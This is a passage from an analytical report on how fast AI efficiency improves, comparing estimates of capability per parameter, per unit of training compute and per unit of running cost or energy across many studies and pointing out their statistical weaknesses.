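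Other benchmarks show a similar split between facts and reasoning. Li collected developers' published scores for open models and estimated the monthly change at a fixed size:

| Benchmark | Models | R² with log size | Change at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
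| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |

Among models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year, while SimpleQA scores barely changed. The size of the gap is uncertain because the samples are small and developers choose which results to publish. The arrival of reasoning models may also explain some of the rise on GPQA Diamond.

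Li's question selection is a weakness. He used six "landmark" models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, to sort the questions into tiers, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong. Many of those questions were probably ambiguous. But the rule also removes real exceptions to the pattern that larger models recall more, which makes the relationship with size look tighter, and probably steeper, than it is. A steeper line also raises the gain that the Densing Law supposedly predicts, because that gain is proportional to β₁. Benjamin and Lawrence refitted the regression without the open landmark models and still found no trend over time. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since the questions selected using those models were still in the test. The flat result on SimpleQA is reassuring because Li's landmarks weren't used to choose its questions,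 though it rests on only ten models.

Refusals are another problem, because a model that declines to answer now gets the same zero as one that answers wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, a gap that would correspond to a 22-fold difference in size on Li's line. But Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. A model's habits of answering or declining come largely from post-training, the stage in which developers teach it how to respond, and they can make it look much smaller than it is. The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60.1% when it answered directly and 77.3% when it reasoned first, with the same parameters and therefore the same stored facts.

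If newer models refuse more often, the test will understate their progress. But to hide growth at the Densing Law's pace, refusals would have had to lower open models' scores by an extra 14 points every year, or about 38 points over the period. The first version of the study penalised wrong answers but not refusals, which favoured cautious models, and it also found no improvement (−0.0010 a month). Benjamin and Lawrence then adjusted for developer and model family, among other variations, and every estimate stayed within 0.004 of zero. Their checks are important because Li says AI agents produced the first version in about four days and nobody reviewed it before he posted it. Refusals could still hide a slow improvement, with a doubling time of a year or more.

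Changing the denominator affects the result much more. When Li replaced total parameters with active ones, using the same models and scores, the monthly gain rose from 0.0013 to 0.0084, about two-thirds of the Densing Law's prediction. Newer models are more often mixtures of experts, so their active counts leave out many of the parameters that can store facts, and the difference appears in the regression as improvement over time. Density measured by active parameters could therefore jump when several developers switch to sparser designs, even if capability per stored parameter does not improve.

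### Factual recall as a control series

Recall follows total size closely, and this relationship has changed little over time, so recall can serve as a control for interpreting changes in reasoning scores. Suppose that reasoning scores jump among models that analysts believe to be the same size. If recall stays on its earlier trend, the size estimates are probably about right, and the gain came from something that improves skills more than storage. If recall jumps too, analysts should first suspect that the new models are larger than they thought.

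GPT-5.5, for example, scored 82.6% on Li's questions, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4, a difference that corresponds to a more than fourfold increase in size. Li's estimates are too rough to establish that OpenAI made the model four times larger, but they give good reason to question the assumption that the two models are the same size and that GPT-5.5's better reasoning therefore comes from efficiency.

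A jump in recall would be more surprising in an open model, because its size is public. It could mean that developers had found a way to store more facts in each parameter, or had connected the model to an external database. It could also mean that the test questions had leaked into the training data, or that the model had become more willing to guess. Researchers can check most of these explanations by writing new questions, disabling search tools and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. Li says his pipeline can produce new questions in a few hours of computing.

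The control can't identify the cause of a gain in reasoning, because recall at a given size hardly changed between 2023 and 2026 even though developers changed their data, training methods and architectures. The control is also noisy for individual models. A threefold error in size corresponds to about 8 percentage points on Li's line, so a single model would have to score at least that far above the line to stand out. Averaging over ten new models would reduce the threshold to about 2.5 points if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely when several come from the same developer.

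## Capability per unit of training compute

Training compute is a fairer denominator than parameter count because it also includes the effect of the extra tokens that developers now use to train small models. Researchers usually report the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. They call this fall software progress or algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes to it.

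Some researchers pick a score and track the least training compute used to reach it. Others fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time, then use the fitted constants to calculate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. For language models, central estimates of this reduction range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, and much of that range comes from the choice of method.

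### The least compute that reaches a given score

An early example comes from image recognition. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later networks and recorded how much compute each used to first match that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction each year. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

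Small choices in the measurement changed the result substantially. Networks train in repeated passes through the data, and the standard settings cut the size of each parameter adjustment tenfold after 30 passes. Many of the newer networks matched AlexNet's accuracy on pass 31, right after the cut. When Hernandez and Brown made the reduction gradual, the measured efficiency gain often rose two- to fourfold, though the networks' final accuracy hardly changed. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

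Hernandez and Brown also used their result to estimate effective compute, meaning the compute that 2012 methods would have needed, if scaled up, to match the most advanced systems of 2018. Between those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency at AlexNet's level improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They thought 25 was probably too low, because a fixed-score measure includes only gains made after some system first reaches the score. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own efficiency gain over earlier methods. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute that AlphaGo used.

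*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the fixed-score method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average over ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds five points apart, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope gives a 16-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score. A weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives nearly 60-fold.

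The slopes at individual thresholds vary widely. The compute needed fell about 9-fold a year for a score of 20, 210-fold for 25, 26-fold for 35, and about 30,000-fold for 45. The last figure comes from six models released within seven months, starting with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, a difference too large to be explained by a week of software progress. Leaving out the threshold of 45 would reduce the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold but barely change the median, so the median seems the better summary.

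One critic argued that the results were largely due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for weak training recipes with huge amounts of compute, making later models look impressive by comparison. Scher repeated the analysis without either model. The weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. The critic still considered the method unreliable, because its results varied so widely with choices that shouldn't matter much. But the two disagreed little about the rate itself. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction in the compute needed for a score of 65, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

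Models missing from the data may be a more serious problem than models that wasted compute. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier, and plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it. Including it would have lowered the line's starting point and made the slope less steep.

Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in their *Rosetta Stone* paper, using narrow bands of their stitched capability scale instead of thresholds. They found reductions in training compute of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but considered the method too unreliable for their main result. As an example of how it can go wrong, they noted that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold monthly saving over a year gives a 244 million-fold reduction.

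A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. Scher compared two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months apart. The base versions perform about equally well, but Alibaba used about a tenth of the compute to train the newer one. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall 40-fold in a year. This is only one pair of models, and the compute figure leaves out any larger model that helped train the smaller one.

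### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The fixed-score method measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is how much software improvements raise the capability of the best models at a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with today's compute. Nobody uses that much compute on methods that are years out of date, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

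The catch-up rate may be faster than the frontier rate because followers can train on the leading models' outputs and already know that the goal is attainable. But going by Hernandez and Brown's argument about AlexNet, software may sometimes save the most compute when it first makes a capability possible, before the catch-up measure has begun. Policymakers need the catch-up rate to estimate how soon dangerous capabilities will spread, while the frontier rate matters for whether AI systems could speed up their own development with a fixed supply of chips.

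*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the compute saved by better methods between two dates can have two values. We could ask how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a 2024 model, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match a 2020 model. The answers agree if the newer methods save the same factor at every scale. But suppose they save 4-fold on a training run of 2020's size and 20-fold on one of 2024's size. Then the rate of progress is 1.4-fold a year if we match the 2020 model and 2.1-fold a year if we match the 2024 model.

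### Adding time to a scaling law

Researchers can also estimate how much of an improvement in capability comes from compute and count the rest as software progress, without waiting for models to match a score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth not explained by increases in capital and labour. In both cases, any error in estimating the contribution of the measured inputs carries over into the residual.

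Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the best-known estimate of this kind. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their sizes, amounts of training data, and losses on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. For their main analysis they used at most three models from any one paper, which left about 180. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

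L = E + (A/N^α)e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. Each year, better software multiplies the size term by e^(−p) and the data term by e^(−q). Multiplying the size term by e^(−p) has the same effect on loss as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(p/α), so a model's effective parameters grow by that factor each year even if its actual size stays the same. Effective data grows by e^(q/β). The doubling times are

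T_N = (α/p) ln 2 and T_D = (β/q) ln 2

Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rates add up, and effective compute doubles every T_C months, where

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective data every 14.5 months, for example, effective compute would double about every 8.4 months. That is also the paper's central estimate (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, the compute required falls 2.7-fold a year (interval: 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold). Many later writers round the 2.7-fold figure to threefold.

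The paper compares about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The preferred version omits E, which the data could not determine precisely. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data gave an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The narrow interval therefore understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that one version of the formula is correct.

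The pooled estimate implies that software improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. But the authors never saw a compute saving of even 10,000-fold between models in their data. They warn that their results are not good evidence that a tiny new model could match a very large old one, because recent methods may save less compute at small scales.

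### If some labs have better software

The formula assumes that all models published on the same date have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this could bias the result. To keep the algebra simple, he considered only the data term. Taking logarithms and allowing labs to differ gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − q(Y − Y₀) − βε

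Here ε measures how far a lab's software is ahead of the average for its date, which the researcher fitting the formula can't observe. The rate of progress is q/β. Suppose that labs with better software collect less data because they can already beat their competitors without it. Large datasets will then tend to go with worse software, so extra data will seem to help less than it does. The estimate of β will be too low, which makes q/β too high. If the labs with the most data also have the best software, the estimate of β will be too high and the estimated rate of progress too low.

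Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. When the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 between dataset size and software quality produced an estimate of 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5%. He cautions that these figures depend on his assumption about how much labs differ.

Some evidence suggests that the real bias makes progress look too fast. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold software fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. If bias explains the whole difference, the study's estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Correcting it means dividing the exponent by nine, not the yearly factor of 2.7. Applied to all of effective compute, this correction would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the yearly factor to about 1.12.

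Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate. The 2024 study had already offered another explanation for its low β, the scale of the models in its dataset. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, later wrote for Epoch AI that Whitfill's objection was potentially devastating. His main reply was that several different methods point to fast progress. But most of those methods also rely on observing models whose developers chose how much compute to use, which is what Whitfill objects to, so their agreement isn't very reassuring.

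Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is better evidence. OpenAI trained them about five years apart with about the same amount of compute, and the newer model scores much higher on MMLU. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Ho converted the difference into a compute saving of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. If software saved only 12% a year, five years of progress would be equivalent to less than a doubling of compute. The comparison involves only two models, one of which reasons before answering, but it makes a ninefold bias hard to believe, though a smaller bias would be much harder to rule out.

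### Separating developers from dates

Allowing each developer its own level of efficiency removes part of the problem. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left-hand side of the equation is the logit, or log-odds, of y, the model's MMLU-Pro score adjusted for guessing. C is the model's training compute. The term δ is a shift shared by all models released in the same period, of which there are three, each nine months to a year long. The term ν is a shift shared by all models from the same developer, and ε is the remainder for the individual model.

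Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, and moving from the first period to the last adds 0.692. To convert the second figure into compute, Mertens and colleagues calculated how much extra compute would have the same effect:

M = 10^(δ/β) = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

A gain in compute can also be converted back into a change in score. A 7.5-fold increase in compute is 0.875 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so it adds 0.875 × 0.79 ≈ 0.69 to the log-odds. That doubles the odds, so a model that would have scored 50% in the first period would score about 67% in the last with the same compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the shared gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

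This annual rate is uncertain, and the results don't follow a smooth 3.5-fold trend. The standard error of the compute slope is 0.192, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. Even with the period effect fixed at 0.692, the shared gain could be anywhere from 4-fold to 47-fold. The middle period's coefficient was 0.702, slightly higher than the last period's, so the regression shows no shared progress after the middle period. Among the 122 models from major developers, the total shared gain is only about 2.2-fold and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

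Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Microsoft's models perform as well as small developers' models trained with about 60 times more compute, while for DeepSeek the figure is 2.3 times. Even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Shared progress, at 3.5-fold a year, would take about three years to produce a gain that large, so one unusually efficient model is poor evidence that the trend has changed. On the hardest MATH problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grows to 186-fold, and shared progress rises to 11-fold a year.

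Some of the 41-fold spread probably comes from errors in the data rather than real differences in efficiency. Most of the 809 models come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and many are modified versions of the same base models. Mertens and colleagues assigned these versions the base model's training data. For several closed models, they had to use compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. An error in a model's compute becomes part of ε and looks like unusually high or low efficiency.

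Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The best model of the first period, Llama 2-70B, had an adjusted score of 30.2%, and the best model of the last period, GPT-4.5, had 84.6%, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. The nearly 5,000-fold increase in estimated compute accounts for a rise of 2.9, shared progress for 0.7 and the difference between the developers for 0.3. These add up to more than 2.5 because both models scored below the regression's predictions, and GPT-4.5 fell further short. GPT-4.5's compute is one of the uncertain estimates, but the broad conclusion holds without it. If DeepSeek-V3 is used as the best model instead, compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8.

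At lower levels of performance, software made much more difference. The least compute a major developer had used to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this reduction. Including small developers raises the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold. But Minitron was made by pruning and distilling a larger model, and its compute figure excludes the compute used to train that model.

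The 50-fold and 7.5-fold figures come from the same dataset and cover similar periods. The 50-fold figure follows the most efficient model to pass a threshold, while the 7.5-fold figure averages over all models after removing differences between developers. A gap of this kind could explain much of the disagreement between Scher's estimate and the regressions. Removing those differences only partly addresses Whitfill's objection, because a developer can still choose how much compute to spend on each model after seeing how well its latest methods work.

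### Estimating the return to compute first

The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses another method to separate the effects of compute and software, which tend to improve together. Ho and colleagues estimated k, the slope of capability against log compute, by averaging the slopes within each of the three generations of Llama models, where compute varies but the recipe hardly does. They then used the result, k = 0.168, to infer the software quality of every other model. Among models that set capability records, software quality rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

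This result depends heavily on the choice of slope. The rate is 4-fold a year with the slope from Llama 2 and 20-fold with the slope from Llama 3.1. Allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate, the range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Each generation provides only four models for estimating the slope. With a lower slope, extra compute seems to add less capability, so more of the observed improvement is attributed to software.

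Ho and colleagues also estimated the slope from all models with known compute, which gave 0.22 and a rate of 2.7-fold a year. This slope is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the gains from software to compute. Ho and colleagues then put compute and release date into a single regression, which should in principle separate the effects of compute and software, and got a rate of 20-fold a year. The two estimates use nearly the same models and capability scale, so most of the difference comes from how the analyst divides the gains between compute and software.

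The rate also depends on which models count as the frontier. The central estimate is 6-fold a year if the frontier is the most capable models, and 9-fold if it is the models with the best software for their date. The most capable model isn't always the most efficient, because a developer can take the lead by spending more.

### What the spread means for a baseline

The table converts the main estimates into annual reductions in training compute.

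| Estimate | Method | Data | Period | Reduction per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed score | Image classifiers | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| MIRI, median | Fixed score | Language models on a ten-benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16× | None given |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Fixed score | As above | 2023–2025 | About 60× | None given |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Judgement | Own results and earlier estimates | Around 2025–2026 | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
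| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with time | About 180 language models, loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with period and developer effects | 809 language models, MMLU-Pro | 2022–2025 | About 3.5× | None given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Slope from Llama models | Stitched capability scale | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama generations) |
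| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best software | Slope from Llama models | As above | 2023–2025 | 9× | 3–40× (across Llama generations) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, capability records | Slope from all models | As above | 2023–2025 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, single regression | Compute and date together | As above | 2023–2025 | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct | Fixed capability band | As above | 2023–2025 | 10× (median) | 2–400× (across bands) |
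| Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement | Published estimates | As of 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The last row is Anson Ho's own view, which he says could change from day to day. It covers all training compute, including post-training, which the other estimates mostly miss because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for it. This could explain why his guess is higher than most of the regression results. He notes that a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, which is uncomfortable because the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and from methods whose benefits grow with scale.

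Writers who need a single rate have chosen different ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a 3-fold gain in software by 1.5-fold growth in computing power per dollar and 2.5-fold growth in investment, then rounds the product down to a 10-fold annual increase in effective compute. With Ho's best guess for software, the product would be more than 37-fold.

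The rate of efficiency progress that a forecast assumes can decide its result. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without any more chips or human researchers. They could in 49% of all his simulations, but in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

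Whether progress appears to have departed from its trend depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls tenfold next year. Against a baseline of threefold a year, progress has more than doubled in speed on a log scale. Against a tenfold baseline its speed hasn't changed, and against a 20-fold baseline it has slowed by about a quarter. An analyst who took the baseline from the 2024 scaling-law study and measured new models by Scher's method would probably report an acceleration even if the pace of software progress had stayed the same.

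The baseline and the new measurement therefore have to come from the same method, with the same benchmarks and the same rules for including distilled and reasoning models. Some errors then cancel. If the estimates of training compute are all too high by the same factor, the lines in Scher's method keep the same slope. An error in the *Rosetta Stone* slope doesn't fully cancel, because the analyst uses that slope twice, first to subtract the effect of compute from each model's capability and then to convert the remainder into a compute saving. If training compute grows steadily, faster growth in capability will still show up as faster software progress, but the size of the acceleration will depend on the slope. If compute starts to grow faster, a slope that is too low will make software progress seem to speed up even when it hasn't. Other errors change over time, for example because closed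 developers stop publishing the compute behind their best models, or because the most efficient labs start to spend more than their rivals instead of less.

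## Capability per unit of running cost

A model's size and training compute stay the same however many tokens it writes to answer a question, but the cost of the answer grows with the number of tokens. Reasoning models often write many times more tokens than earlier models, so when they score higher for their size, some of the gain comes from using more compute on each answer.

Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, isolated the effect of reasoning by using hybrid models, which can either answer directly or reason first. They compared 44 pairs of runs, with and without reasoning, using the same model and hardware within each pair, and measured the energy the chips used. Reasoning raised the average score on seven benchmarks by a median of 4.5 points and multiplied energy use by about 3.7. In eight pairs, reasoning lowered the score, at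 least partly because more answers hit the length limit before they were finished.

### Operations per solved task

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it writes. Suppose that a dense model with 8 billion parameters writes 20,000 tokens to answer a question, and one with 100 billion parameters writes 500:

small model: 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 20,000 = 3.2 × 10^14 operations

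large model: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × 500 = 1.0 × 10^14 operations

If both models solve the same share of problems, the small one has 12.5 times the capability density but needs 3.2 times as many operations. It would use fewer operations than the large one only if it wrote fewer than 6,250 tokens.

Dividing the operations per attempt by the share of problems solved gives the operations per solved task. If the small model solves 80% of the problems and the large one 25%, both use 4 × 10^14 operations per solved task. That equality is misleading for anyone who needs the harder problems solved. Like points per parameter, the ratio can favour a model that uses few operations per attempt but solves only easy problems, so comparing operations per attempt at the same score is safer.

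The two-operation rule also flatters small models that write long answers, as Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, point out. It leaves out attention, the step that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. For this step, the chip has to read stored data about every earlier token, called the KV cache. For a short prompt, their estimate of the cost of an answer is roughly

cost = 2PL + (r + I)DL²

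P is the number of active parameters, L the number of tokens written, and D the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on the design of the attention step, and the factor I converts memory traffic into an equivalent number of operations. The first term is the two-operation rule. The second grows with the square of the answer's length. Sadhukhan and colleagues put it at 10 to 1,000 times the first for answers of more than 4,096 tokens.

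Small models are affected most, because the cache shrinks much less than the model does. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a 3.5 GB cache, nearly three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB. On competition mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models at equal running cost, even at accuracies below 40%. Sadhukhan and colleagues calculated these running costs from the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip rather than measuring them, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, the small model in the example above is probably at more than a 3.2-fold disadvantage.

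### What customers pay

Outsiders can't count operations for closed models of undisclosed size, but they can see the prices, which are usually in dollars per million tokens.

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI used the fixed-score method, with price in place of training compute, to measure how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen. GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The fitted price of matching GPT-4's score falls 40-fold a year, although the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold.

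Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, across six benchmarks and a range of scores. The 900-fold trend is based on four models released within seven months. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it writes far more tokens.

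Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with that problem by calculating the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where t is time in years. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. Their main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

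Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models alone to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can run an open model, so competing providers should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a fall in price is less likely to reflect shrinking profit margins. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year. The table gives the annual reduction in price, with 90% intervals.

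| Sample | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Unbeaten models, open and closed | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) |
| Unbeaten open models | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) |
| Unbeaten open models, hardware removed | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| All open models, hardware removed | 0.85× (0.4–1.7) | 1.9× (1.0–3.6) |

Their estimate that algorithms cut running costs about threefold a year comes from the third row. The hardware correction may be slightly too large. According to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite for it, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which is a 23% fall in cost. With that figure, the estimates would be 3.5 and 3.6.

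The choice of sample matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. This is less than the assumed fall in hardware costs, so the estimate adjusted for those costs is below one. They argue that unbeaten models are a better guide to what is technically possible, because many developers aim for speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't cover. That is reasonable, but, as with record densities, the price of a given score among unbeaten models would fall somewhat even if new models were no more efficient on average.

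The correction for competition, which removes closed models, is also rough. A cut in a model's token price reduces the cost of running both benchmarks by the same factor, but removing closed models barely changes the estimate for GPQA Diamond and cuts the one for Mock AIME by more than half. The difference may be noise, or closed models may have improved faster at competition mathematics, which would be technical progress.

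Gundlach and colleagues offer three reasons why their declines are slower than Epoch AI's. They count the tokens that models use, they leave out an early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch AI's checks cast doubt on the first two. It found that the cost of running whole benchmarks had fallen about as fast as token prices; the largest gap was 200-fold against 400-fold a year. When it dropped the data from before 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. The number of models and the mix of scores seem the most likely explanations. Gundlach and colleagues found that declines varied across bands of GPQA Diamond scores, from 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band to 31-fold in the highest, and a single regression averages over them.

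The price of reaching a given score fell, but the price of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Among the unbeaten models, GPQA Diamond scores improved by 1.30 log-odds a year, but by only 0.68 when the regression held price constant. About half of that progress therefore came with higher spending per question. For Mock AIME, holding price constant reduced the trend only from 2.6 to 2.2 log-odds a year.

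The threefold estimate matters for forecasts of AI-driven research because running cost determines how many AI researchers a fixed supply of chips can run. Tadepalli considers the GPQA Diamond figure the closest available measure of this, but it comes from few models over a short period. He therefore pools it with three estimates from training, which lowers the estimated rate to about 2.5-fold a year. A forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), accepts the threefold rate but attributes most of it to distilling ever-better large models into small ones.

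### Energy per answer

Measuring energy instead of price avoids the problem of profit margins, since a chip draws the same power whatever the customer pays. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy per watt for models small enough to run on a local machine. It paired the best such model of each year with a leading local chip, from Mixtral-8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 in 2023 to gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in those two years.

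A watt is one joule per second, so accuracy per watt does not account for how long an answer takes. If a model reasons ten times longer at the same power and reaches the same accuracy, its accuracy per watt is unchanged but its accuracy per joule falls to a tenth. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per joule rose 18-fold over their study period. For both measures, they attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and the rest to hardware (a factor of 1.7 for accuracy per watt and 5.9 for accuracy per joule).

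The factor of 3.1 is the rise in the share of queries answered successfully, from 23.2% to 71.3%. It doesn't include any energy saved by the newer model, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters compared with about 13 billion for Mixtral. Some of the saving attributed to hardware may therefore come from the model. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1 as similar to their own result, but theirs is a yearly fall in cost at a fixed score, whereas the 3.1 is a two-year rise in accuracy, or about 1.8-fold a year.

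Yang and Armour looked for a trend in 86 open models released between July 2024 and August 2026. On their three main hardware platforms, energy per benchmark point rose 1.07- to 1.77-fold a year, but all three 95% intervals were consistent with no change. The best result on each platform still improved 5- to 32-fold over the oldest models. This resembles the pattern in the price data, where the cheapest ways to reach a score improved quickly but the average open model did not. The sample has few models from before mid-2025, so the analysis could easily miss a moderate trend.

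Energy figures also depend heavily on the equipment. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites measurements of 3 to 4 joules per token for LLaMA-65B on Nvidia's older V100 chips and 0.39 joules for Llama 3-70B on newer H100s at 8-bit precision. The models are almost the same size, so most of the roughly tenfold reduction probably came from the chips, the lower precision and the serving software.

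Batching can matter just as much, because a provider that handles many requests together reads the parameters from memory once for the whole batch. Yang and Armour found that serving one request at a time took, on average, 6.6 times as much energy per token as their normal setup. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that batches of 64 raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold. A service could therefore become several times more efficient just by attracting more users.

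Token counts are easier to collect than energy readings but are a poor substitute for them. In Yang and Armour's tests, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote nearly the same number of tokens, but their energy use differed 23-fold.

### Which measures would reveal a new architecture

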